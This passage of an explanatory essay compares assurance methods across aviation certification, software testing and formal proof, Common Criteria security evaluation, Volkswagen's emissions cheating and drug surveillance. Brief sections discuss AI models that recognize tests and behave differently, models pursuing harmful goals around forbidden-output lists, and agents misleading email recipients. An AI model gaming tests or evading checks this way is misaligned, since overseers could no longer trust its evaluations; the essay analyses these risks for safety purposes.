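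American law allows the FAA to delegate much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer, who act on its behalf. The agency has too few specialists to check every drawing and test itself. In October 2019, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries reported that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's case for it independently. The House committee cited a 2016 survey at Boeing in which 39% of responding employees with delegated powers perceived potential undue pressure.

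The physics behind both crashes was already understood. Engineers knew that sensors fail, and could have worked out beforehand what MCAS would do with a false reading. When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, MCAS compared both sensors, acted only once each time the nose rose too high and could no longer overpower the pilots. Pilots also had to train for such failures in a simulator. The FAA's 2024 guidance, which carries out a law Congress passed after the crashes, puts more emphasis on documenting failures and pilots' response times. Manufacturers should now verify that crews will recognize a warning and can act in time, but the guidance still gives no error rate for pilots.

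### Machine learning in aircraft

A neural network can make the thrust reverser decision with a single unit. Let each condition count as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and let the reversers deploy if

2A + B + C > 2.5

This gives the right answer for all eight combinations. But the code now contains only one condition, whether the sum exceeds 2.5, so tests 1 and 2 achieve full MC/DC. If training had set the weight of C to 0.3 instead of 1, the reversers would fail to deploy when only the right wheels were down, but both tests would still pass. The error would be in a learned number, and coverage criteria apply only to the decisions in the code.

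A large neural network has millions of numerical parameters, and its code is mostly multiplication and addition, so a single input may run nearly all of that code. Testers could treat each internal unit as a condition that is on or off, but they could not tell whether its effect was correct because no requirement describes what the unit should do. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of a draft standard for machine learning in aviation, also notes that nobody can directly trace a machine-made design to the functions it should perform.

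The draft relies instead on requirements for the training data, the learning process and the performance of the finished model. Its first edition covers only models that learn from labeled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also goes no higher than level C, so developers cannot use it for a function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, in a later edition. EUROCAE lists a study of what that would require, with a target date of June 2027.

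The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover AI that assists people (level 1) or works in a team with them (level 2), according to Unmanned Airspace, and leave generative AI for later. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also extended its concept paper, which is guidance and not a rule, to reinforcement learning and to level 3 (advanced automation), where a person may supervise from a distance or not be present.

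One of the systems shown at EASA's September conference organizes information for pilots and compares their options, but leaves the decision to them. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the label "AI" is no reason to accept less control or understanding of a system. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. It proposes introducing AI step by step, starting with lower-stakes uses, but sets no requirements.

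Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, writes that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee failure rates of around one in 100 million per hour. Engineers can sometimes compensate by adding a conventional program that checks a neural network's output. For example, if a network estimates the runway's position from camera images, the program could reject any estimate that conflicts with satellite navigation. The engineers would then have to show that the network and the check rarely fail together, as they would for two elevator channels.

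## Testing software and proving it correct

Auditors ask how thoroughly developers tested a program because even a tiny program accepts too many inputs to test them all. Take a function that returns the absolute value of a whole number, so that 5 and −5 both give 5. The obvious program needs two rules, returning −x if x is negative and x otherwise. If x has 64 binary digits, there are 2^64 possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10^19. A computer testing a billion per second would need about 585 years.

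This absolute-value program is wrong on exactly one input, −2^63. That is the smallest signed 64-bit integer, and its absolute value does not fit because the largest is 2^63 − 1. On most computers the arithmetic wraps around and the program returns −2^63 unchanged. A billion tests on random inputs have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of including that number.

### What each kind of test finds

In a unit test, a programmer chooses an input, writes down the right answer and has the computer check the program's output against it. Unit tests find mistakes in the cases that programmers think of, and they catch later changes that break working code. A programmer who tests the absolute value function on 5, −5 and 0 will see nothing wrong, but an experienced tester would also try the smallest and largest numbers and find the error.

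Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly corrupted inputs. It reaches cases nobody thought of and is good at finding crashes and memory errors. Wrong answers that don't crash the program are harder to catch. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

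Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, got around this problem for compilers, which translate source code into instructions for the processor. Their tool, Csmith, generated random programs in C. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote suggested which. This works only if each test program has a single correct result, so Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined.

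In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested, including some that engineers routinely use for safety-critical equipment, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, a very common compiler, mistranslated a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so it returned "true". Comparing the compilers would still miss a mistake that they all shared.

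In a field trial, developers give an early version to real users. Field trials reveal failures that depend on equipment, data or habits that testers did not reproduce. They can also show that a program that meets its specification is not what its users need. Common failures turn up first, and failures that require a rare input may not turn up at all. For example, an ordinary user will probably never ask for the absolute value of −2^63, though an attacker might.

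### From a specification to a checked proof

Formal verification covers every input by reasoning about the program instead of running it. For the absolute value function it goes like this:

1. Write a specification, a precise statement of what must be true. Here, for every x, the result is at least zero and equals either x or −x.
2. Build a model of the program, a mathematical description of what each instruction does.
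3. Prove that the model meets the specification. If x is zero or more, the program returns x, which is at least zero. If x is negative, it returns −x, which is greater than zero.
4. Run a proof checker, a program that confirms that each step follows by the rules of logic.

The proof in step 3 replaces 2^64 tests with two cases, but it is valid only for ordinary whole numbers, which have no upper limit. If the model describes 64-bit numbers correctly, the second case fails at −2^63 and the checker rejects the proof. The programmer must then fix the program or exclude that input from the specification. If the model uses unlimited numbers, the checker accepts the proof, even though the real program returns a negative number for that input.

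Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits AI models well because the checker rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the AI makes things up along the way. The checker does not catch a wrong model of the program or a wrong specification.

### seL4 and the edge of a proof

An operating system's kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine every other program on the computer. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, described what they believed was the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel meets its specification. Verifying the kernel's 8,700 lines of C took about 20 person-years.

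The researchers worked with three descriptions of the kernel. The first is an abstract specification that gives the effect of every request a program can make, the second adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third is the C code. They proved that each later description allows only behavior that the one before it allows. So if their assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or performs an unsafe operation.

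About 80% of the properties they proved concerned invariants, facts that must stay true as the kernel runs. For example, if the kernel keeps its waiting programs in a linked list, every link must point to the right place, and the researchers had to show that no other code in the kernel could damage the list. They also designed the kernel to be provable by running it on a single processor, with interruptions from other devices mostly switched off.

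The team assumed that the compiler, 600 lines of assembly code, the startup code, the cache management and the hardware were correct. Klein said that "each proof has to stop somewhere", and that with more resources researchers could remove almost all of these assumptions. The team has since extended the proof to the kernel's binary code, according to Trustworthy Systems' *L4.Verified*.

The Csmith study shows why it matters which parts of a program have been proved correct. One of the compilers it tested, CompCert, came with a proof that its main stages translate programs correctly. Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time to test it. In a passage quoted in *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), they report that CompCert had none of the bugs they had found in the middle stages of every other compiler. They did find bugs in unproved parts of CompCert, and these bugs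 caused it to silently produce incorrect code.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes described the same pattern in April 2026 in a compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct in the language Lean. About 105 million fuzzing runs found no memory errors in the verified code. They found a crash in the part that reads archive files, which had no proofs, and a memory error in the software that runs every Lean program.

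One of the main theorems about this program is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. By itself, the theorem would also be true of a program that left the data unchanged, since it does not require the compressed version to be smaller.

### The 2026 proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described work with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude wrote proofs about 123 libraries in OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. Each fuzz test calls a library through a small program, or entry point, and checks for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into specifications by requiring that no input cause a crash.

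EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for 239 entry points, the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into the code). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. The proofs assume that the program runs in a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with all its code in one file and a fixed amount of memory, and that Linux behaves as modeled.

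The work took a few weeks. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. In those cases the proof applies to the repaired library, not the version people were already using.

This guarantee is much weaker than seL4's. A library that decodes images could produce the wrong picture every time and still satisfy it. The guarantee also doesn't cover faulty hardware, programs with several threads, or functions that no fuzz test calls. Most laptops and servers don't have RISC-V processors, so these proofs don't apply to the compiled code they run. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a whole Linux program for x86 processors,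 which are far more common and harder to model.

OpenNET reports that Claude also proved a stronger kind of property, that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to the published standard.

### Writing down the property

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in the specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a test of AI systems that translate mathematics for a proof checker. One system translated the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45), but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number x satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false claim became provable. The paper also cites an AI agent that got 89.5% of graduate-level statements past the checker's test of form, though only 60.5% were faithful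 to the original.

Behavioral tests can help check a specification. In the same project as the library proofs, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it met a formal specification of how Python behaves. To check whether that specification was right, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases and that the rest were known edge cases.

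A proof is a form of mechanistic understanding because it derives a program's behavior from what each instruction does, and so covers untested inputs. Unlike a failure rate estimated from tests, it doesn't depend on an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. It holds even if an attacker chooses the inputs or the program behaves differently during tests. Nobody will read 180 million lines of proof, but people can rely on them if they understand the statement being proved, trust the proof checker and have good reason to think that the formal model matches the program.

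All of this requires writing down the statement to be proved. Yang and colleagues thought that automated verification could not catch many compiler bugs because the relevant specifications "were never written down in a precise way".

### "Has no harmful goal" as a specification

A neural network is easy to model mathematically, because its weights and the arithmetic that combines them already form a complete description. Specifying "has no harmful goal" is harder, because it would require a formula about the network's inputs, outputs or weights, and every obvious candidate formula has a serious problem.

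Developers might require that no output ever cause serious harm. To state this precisely, they would need a mathematical model of the world the outputs affect, including the people who read them, because whether an output causes harm depends on more than its text. For example, a program that searches a company's network for weak points could help an administrator secure the network or an intruder break into it.

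A list of forbidden outputs is precise, so developers could try to prove, for instance, that a model never prints a particular password. But a model with a harmful goal could pursue it through outputs not on the list.

They could also have a second network score each output for harm, and try to prove that the score always stays below a limit. Any mistake the second network makes then becomes part of the specification. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications.

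The most direct specification would be that the weights contain no harmful goal. Researchers cannot use it because they do not know which patterns of weights make up a goal.

The right formula would be extremely valuable, because a proof would hold whether or not a model recognizes that it is being tested. Without a proof, developers have only tests. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance for a general-purpose AI system, since its possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited. Sifakis complains that institutions publish requirements for the cognitive properties of AI, often without the methods needed to validate them.

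### What researchers can prove about networks

Narrower properties can be proved. For example, the single unit discussed earlier deploys an aircraft's thrust reversers if 2A + B + C > 2.5, where A is the pilot's lever and B and C are weight on the left and right wheels. If A is 0, the sum is at most 1 + 1 = 2, so the reversers cannot deploy unless the pilot has pulled the lever. Trying to prove that they deploy whenever the lever is pulled and either set of wheels is down would also reveal the faulty weight of 0.3 for C that the two MC/DC tests missed, because the sum with only the right wheels down would be 2.3.

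Larger networks are harder to verify. A common type of unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. With 300 such units there are 2^300 combinations of these two cases, but a good proof program can rule out most of them in large groups. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford applied this method to networks of that size that advise drones on avoiding collisions. They proved, for example, that within set ranges of distance and speed, most of these networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

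Researchers can prove that an image classifier will keep the same label for a given photo if the brightness of each pixel changes by less than a certain amount. The proof does not show that the label is correct, and it applies only to that photo.

These properties concern quantities with an agreed meaning, such as angle or brightness. Most of the networks in such proofs are also millions of times smaller than a leading language model. AI systems that write proofs may well make it possible to verify models of that size, but that would not help developers who cannot state what they want to prove.

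Developers can instead prove properties of the ordinary software around a model. If an AI agent runs on a kernel like seL4, they could aim to prove that it cannot open a file without permission, whatever the model outputs. Such a proof limits the damage an agent can do and requires no knowledge of its goals. However, the agent can still do harm within its permissions. For example, an agent that is allowed to send email can mislead the recipient.

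## Security evaluation: certifying products against people who want them to fail

A failure rate estimated from tests holds only if inputs arrive by chance, in the proportions of the operational profile, but an attacker chooses them. Suppose that a payment system leaks a customer's PIN when it receives one particular 64-bit number, and works perfectly otherwise. If it processes a billion random numbers a day, the leak will happen about once in 50 million years. An attacker who works out the number can cause the leak today, and as often as they like after that.

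Failures also stop being independent, because an attack that opens one smart card will often open every card of the same design.

Security evaluators therefore assess whether a product can withstand attack by people with a stated level of skill and budget, rather than estimating how often it will fail.

### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

In 1970 a US Defense Department task force under Willis Ware proposed ways to certify shared computers that held classified information. Its proposals became the basis of the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, *How Certification Systems Fail*, 2012). The National Security Agency, which was responsible for protecting classified information, evaluated the products and rated them on a scale from D to A1. Buyers could easily read too much into a rating. At a 2004 workshop, a panelist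 said of systems rated C2, one of the lower levels, that "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't", according to the National Academies' *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004).

In the 1990s, North American and European governments merged their separate criteria into the Common Criteria, now an international standard. It covers any product with security functions, from smart cards to firewalls. An evaluation has four main steps:

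1. The manufacturer writes a security target, which states what the product protects, against which threats, and what it assumes about its surroundings. Manufacturers usually start from a protection profile, a template for one kind of product.
2. The manufacturer chooses an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7. A higher level doesn't require more security features. It requires more evidence that the claimed features work, such as detailed design documents and more thorough tests.
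3. An accredited laboratory checks this evidence, tests the product and tries to break it.
4. A government body, such as Germany's BSI or France's ANSSI, reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate.

*Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) reports that 5,394 products had received certificates by November 2023, most at a cost of hundreds of thousands of euros.

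### How evaluators score an attack

In the third step, the laboratory looks up known flaws, studies the design for new ones and tries the attacks that seem feasible. It then scores each attack by what an attacker would need. The table gives the factors in the general evaluation manual and applies them to an invented example. An expert spends eight months finding a way to extract a secret key from a device, using specialized equipment and a few hours with a borrowed copy. The expert publishes the method, and a competent technician repeats it in a day.

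| Factor | Range of points | First attack | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | 19 | 0 |
| Skill | 0 (layperson) to 8 (experts in several fields) | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the design | 0 (public) to 11 (known to very few people) | 0 | 0 |
| Access to the product | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built kinds) | 4 | 4 |
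| Total | | 30 | 8 |

Laboratories rate resistance to attack at five levels, which are separate from the seven assurance levels. At the highest level, every attack the laboratory can find must score at least 25 points, and at the lowest, at least 10. The device in the example would therefore pass at the highest level before the expert published the method and fail at every level afterward, even though the device had not changed. Laboratories that test smart cards use a different table, which gives separate scores for finding an attack and for repeating it, so a long search counts for less.

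Manufacturers can also earn points through secrecy. If an attacker needs confidential design documents, the attack's score rises by 7 points, enough to lift it from 18 to the top threshold. This makes sense as long as the documents stay secret and the attack requires them.

### ROCA: a flaw in the keys

The German company Infineon makes certified security chips for identity cards, passports and many other products. Some of these chips generate RSA keys. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who recovers the primes can sign documents in the owner's name. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, a 2017 paper by Nemec, Sys and colleagues, reported that Infineon's software chose these primes from far too small a set. The attack that exploits this flaw became known as ROCA.

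An attacker needed only the public key and rented computers to exploit the flaw. The discoverers' *Public disclosure* put the cost at no more than about $40,000 for a common key length and $80 for a shorter one. The flaw had been in certified devices since at least 2012, about five years before they found it. They confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number might be a hundred or more times higher.

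The researchers found the flaw through statistical patterns in a large number of keys, without taking a chip apart. Behavioral evidence was enough, but only for people who looked for that kind of pattern. Testing whether the keys worked would not have revealed the flaw, because every key signed and decrypted correctly.

Infineon responded that BSI had certified the function and that nobody had found a mathematical weakness during certification. Bernstein and Lange (2017), in *Reconstructing ROCA*, asked whether BSI had ever made Infineon justify its method of choosing primes, which apparently never went through public review. They quote the discoverers' complaint that certification "rewards" secret designs with extra points. Secrecy gave this design little protection. Starting from the discoverers' first, deliberately incomplete announcement, Bernstein and Lange worked out the main ideas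 within a day and had a working attack within a week.

Estonia had issued about 750,000 identity cards with the flawed software, and citizens could use them to vote online. Officials estimated that breaking all of them would cost 60 billion euros. Bernstein and Lange thought an attack would cost thousands of times less. According to *ROCA* (2017), the authorities blocked the affected keys on 3 November 2017 and had seen no evidence of misuse.

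The certificates did not help Estonia learn of the danger in time. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) recounts that an Austrian company's incident report went to all EU members in June. The report named two affected products, but Estonia's cards used a different certified chip with the same software, and the government learned of the danger only in September.

Certified cards had failed in a related way before. *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards* describes how researchers recovered 184 secret keys from cards that Taiwan had issued to its citizens. The cause that time was a faulty random number generator in some of the cards.

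### EUCLEAK: 14 years and about 80 evaluations

A second flaw in Infineon's chips went unnoticed for much longer. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that when a chip signed a message, the time taken by one step varied slightly with a secret number. An attacker could measure the difference from the chip's faint electromagnetic signal and calculate the signing key. The attack worked on the YubiKey 5, a widely used device for logging in to online accounts. Roche estimates that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years, during which the chips and their software went through about 80 evaluations at the two highest levels of resistance to attack.

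By the rule of three, 80 misses in a row imply that each of those evaluations had less than about a 4% chance of finding this flaw, if they were independent. They probably were not. Laboratories can reuse earlier results when a manufacturer certifies a new version, and evaluators who search for the same known kinds of attack will tend to miss the same unknown ones. The later certificates may therefore have added very little evidence to the first.

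Roche took two years, with long pauses, to develop the attack. The equipment cost about 10,000 euros, plus 30,000 for an oscilloscope that Roche thinks was better than necessary. An attacker must also get hold of the device for a few minutes, open its case and usually know the owner's password. Roche therefore advises people to keep using the devices, because they still protect against the far more common theft of passwords by fake websites.

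Roche told Infineon about the flaw in April 2024, and Infineon had tested a fix by late July. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, switched to its own software in May, but customers cannot update the software in keys they already own.

### Claims that leave out the danger

Some products fail at something that nobody certified. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson describe the terminals on which shoppers type their PINs. The protection profile for these terminals requires them to detect or resist any added device that taps the PIN, but researchers had shown that many terminals on the market could not. One model, the Ingenico i3300, had a compartment in the back big enough for such a device. Criminals were carrying out similar attacks on it before the researchers published theirs.

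The i3300 was sold as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it, but no government body had reviewed the work or issued a certificate. The British banks' association called such terminals "evaluated" rather than "certified", a distinction most shopkeepers would probably miss. The researchers could not find out which laboratory had done the evaluation, and they were refused the report when they asked for it. Murdoch and colleagues point out that banks still cite certification in court against customers who dispute a payment, which leaves the customer to pay for a flaw without seeing the evidence.

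A valid certificate can also mislead. The IBM 4758, a device that stores banks' secret keys, reached the top level of FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic equipment. Evaluators had examined its defenses against physical tampering, but not the IBM software that controlled what users could do with the keys. In 2001 Bond showed that someone could extract the keys by giving that software a series of permitted commands. In another case, a manufacturer had a network camera certified on the assumption that no attacker could connect to its local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the camera's network connection.

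### Flaws across the certificate database

To see how common such failures are, Janovsky and colleagues at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, including some of the discoverers of ROCA, compared the public certificates with the US National Vulnerability Database. They found at least one known vulnerability in 362 of 5,356 certified products, or about 7%. But they could match only 684 products to any entry in the database, and more than half of those had a vulnerability. The true share is probably between these two figures, because products often get an entry only when somebody reports a flaw in them.

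About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification. The other 41% were already public, although manufacturers may have fixed some of them in the certified version.

Products with higher assurance levels did not have noticeably fewer vulnerabilities (rank correlation −0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1), but their vulnerabilities were less severe (−0.28). This suggests that stricter evaluations remove some of the worst flaws, but manufacturers may also choose higher levels for simpler products, which have fewer ways to fail badly. The analysis left out smart cards because their makers rarely report flaws to the database.

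In a later study, the same group (Janovsky and colleagues) reported that more than a tenth of all certified products rely on just a dozen chips. The most widely reused chip, with 77 other products built on it directly or indirectly, contained the software with the ROCA flaw. Reuse lets a laboratory examine one component closely instead of many superficially, but it can also spread a flaw in that component to many products.

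### Who pays, and what happens after a patch

Under the Orange Book, the government evaluated products for its own use, but under the Common Criteria, a manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory that evaluates its product, so it has a reason to prefer a lenient one. Laboratories with high standards told Murdoch and colleagues that they had lost business as a result. Governments license the laboratories and approve each certificate, but the researchers knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its license. Outsiders usually can't repeat the tests because the details are confidential.

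Leniency may explain some of the failures, but it doesn't explain EUCLEAK very well. Roche, a specialist in attacks of this kind, first tried another part of the signing process without success, then spent two years on the part that contained the flaw. Even a laboratory under no commercial pressure could easily have missed it in a few months.

Patches create a different problem because a certificate applies to one fixed version of a product, and correcting a flaw produces a new, uncertified version. Customers who must buy certified products may then have to choose between the certified version and the corrected one. Manufacturers can get small changes approved through a maintenance procedure, but Janovsky and colleagues found one such update that came three years after certification and fixed three vulnerabilities that were already public. Another update only revised the instructions to tell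 users to keep a vulnerable feature switched off. Some manufacturers responded to a new flaw by narrowing the certificate's claims.

Certificates normally last five years. Germany, France and the Netherlands expect a chip that other products build on to be re-evaluated every 18 months. The later study found that 23% of the German references it checked broke this rule, as did 19% of the French ones and 1% of the Dutch.

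European law now addresses some of these complaints. The EU's certification scheme, EUCC, came into use in February 2025 and is based on the Common Criteria. Certificate holders must watch for new vulnerabilities and analyze their effects, and authorities can suspend or withdraw a certificate. A manufacturer can also have its patching procedure evaluated in advance, which makes it easier to fix a flaw without losing the certificate.

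The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers most products with digital components, certified or not. From September 2026, manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. From December 2027, they must also provide security updates, normally for at least five years. These duties shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its correction, so they would not have helped with EUCLEAK during the 14 years when nobody had reported it.

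The best argument for certification is that it makes attacks harder. An attacker can break into much ordinary software from another continent with almost no resources, while EUCLEAK requires a stolen device, laboratory equipment and considerable skill. Buyers can reasonably rely on such a certificate if they know which attacks it covers and treat it as a minimum for the resources an attacker needs, which may fall over time.

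### Old assurance and new attackers

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a discovery that lowers those costs. Researchers at each company were testing unreleased AI models when they discovered that some of the cryptography behind internet security is mathematically weaker than people had thought. According to the statement, the flaws "have always existed". The companies told the US government before announcing the discovery, and they are not publishing their methods.

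According to the statement, the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took this as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent. Even so, both companies moved up their plans to replace their own cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies including Amazon, Apple and Google had backed the government's call for everyone to switch sooner.

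According to the December statement, cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". This is behavioral assurance, and its strength depends on who made the attempts. Unlike a drug's toxicity, which does not depend on how skilled chemists are, an algorithm's security declines as mathematicians become more skilled or AI models start doing their work. Earlier failures to break the algorithm are then weaker evidence that it will withstand new attackers.

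Common Criteria evaluators would not have caught these weaknesses, because the standard does not cover the mathematical strength of cryptographic algorithms. A certified product that uses an affected algorithm may still meet every requirement in its security target. The two companies have not named the algorithms, so buyers cannot yet check which certified products use them.

Signs of this had appeared in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK result is very easy to check, because anyone can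 run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys in a few hours. No such demonstration can show that a scheme has no weaknesses. Researchers can sometimes prove that a program has a particular security property, but for most cryptography the evidence of security is still that capable people have tried to break it and failed.

A five-year certificate makes sense if attackers improve slowly. In 2012 Murdoch and colleagues suggested that advances in criminals' abilities should also trigger recertification. If AI models can quickly reduce the time and skill that an attack requires, authorities may need to rescore old attacks whenever a much stronger model appears.

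### Volkswagen's emissions software

Some manufacturers want a product to pass its test without meeting the standard behind it. Before a manufacturer can sell a car model in the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must certify that the model meets pollution limits. For the main test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published sequence of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust. Every model follows the same sequence, which makes the results comparable but also allows a car's software to recognize the test.

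Starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that monitored the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the laboratory test, the software ran the pollution controls properly. On the road it cut them back, and emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, rose to up to 40 times the legal limit.

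The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, exposed this largely by accident. It expected American diesels to be cleaner than European ones and commissioned West Virginia University to measure them. In 2013 the university's team fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both passed when tested on rollers. The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit on the road.

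Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars and still found too much pollution. They refused to certify the company's 2016 diesels until it explained the results, and it admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software used to cheat.

Repeating the laboratory test would never have exposed the fraud. Suppose that an honest car always passes, that a cheating car passes only if it recognizes the test, and that it does so with probability r each time, independently. By Bayes' rule, n passes in a row multiply the odds that the car is cheating by

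r^n

Each pass multiplies the odds that the car is cheating by r. If r is 1, the odds stay the same however many tests the car passes. If r is 0.99, a hundred passes reduce them only to about 37% of their starting value. If r is 0.5, ten passes reduce them by a factor of about 1,000. Regulators therefore gain far more by making tests hard to recognize, which lowers r, than by running more of them. The same arithmetic applies to AI models that recognize tests.

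Regulators changed their tests accordingly. In September 2015 the EPA told manufacturers that, in addition to the published sequence, it might test any car under conditions that could reasonably be expected in normal driving. The EU had already been preparing a road test, and since September 2017 new models have had to pass it as well as the laboratory test. In the road test, a car carrying portable instruments is driven for 90 to 120 minutes in towns, on country roads and on motorways. The EU at first allowed nitrogen oxide emissions on the road to reach 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and later tightened this. Since 2020 the European Commission has also been able to test cars already on sale and fine manufacturers up to 30,000 euros per car.

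The road test also has published rules on temperature, altitude and driving style, so a manufacturer could still design a car to run clean only under those conditions. Roadside sensors avoid this problem because they measure the exhaust of passing cars without giving the software a test to detect. However, each measurement lasts less than a second, so researchers need many of them to judge a car model.

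## Observation after release: how rare drug harms are found, and how late

Drug regulators need evidence from real use even more than car regulators do, because approval trials can miss rare and late harms. According to The Hospitalist, most pivotal trials, on which the FDA bases its approvals, enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a drug destroys the liver of one patient in 10,000, a trial in which 1,000 people take it has only about a 10% chance of including at least one case, and the researchers could easily dismiss a single case as bad luck.

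Lexchin (2014) adds in *How safe are new drugs?* that some trials begin with a run-in period before random assignment. Researchers can use this period to drop people who forget their tablets or tolerate the treatment badly, but people like them will take the drug after approval.

By the rule of three, ruling out a harm that affects one in 10,000 patients takes a trial of about 30,000, and people who need the drug would have to wait for the result. Regulators therefore approve drugs after smaller trials and keep watching them. Post-market surveillance is the collection and analysis of reports of harm after a product is released, with power to restrict or withdraw it. Specialists call it pharmacovigilance for medicines.

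### Reports, health records and required studies

Much of the evidence comes from spontaneous reports, in which a doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a drug did harm tells the regulator or the manufacturer. Manufacturers must pass on serious, unexpected cases to the FDA within 15 days. The agency's database goes back to 1969 and held about 24 million reports, according to an older FDA presentation. On 11 March 2026 the agency launched a single system to replace this database and several others, RAPS reported.

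Each report describes an adverse event, meaning something bad that happened to a patient who took the drug. The FDA's Dal Pan distinguishes this from an adverse reaction, which the drug caused. Many events would have happened anyway, so analysts look for drugs with an unusually large share of reports about one kind of event. This method is called disproportionality analysis. Suppose that the database contains these reports:

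| | Reports that name the reaction | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new drug | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| All other drugs | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

The ratio of the two shares is

(20 / 1,000) ÷ (100 / 100,000) = 0.02 ÷ 0.001 = 20

If the new drug had no special connection with the reaction, about one of its 1,000 reports would involve that reaction. Twenty is far too many to be likely by chance, so analysts would call this a signal, meaning a reason to investigate further. They would read the individual cases and check, for example, whether the reaction went away when patients stopped taking the drug and came back when they started again.

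The ratio doesn't show how often the drug causes the reaction, because the 1,000 in the table is the number of reports, not patients. The 20 cases could have occurred among 10,000 users or 10 million. The FDA warns that it does not receive a report for every event, that a patient and a company may both report the same event, and that publicity affects how many people report. The ratio can also change while the risk stays the same. If a news story prompts 4,000 people to report nausea from the new drug, the original reaction will appear in 20 of 5,000 reports instead of 20 of 1,000, and the ratio will fall from 20 to 4.

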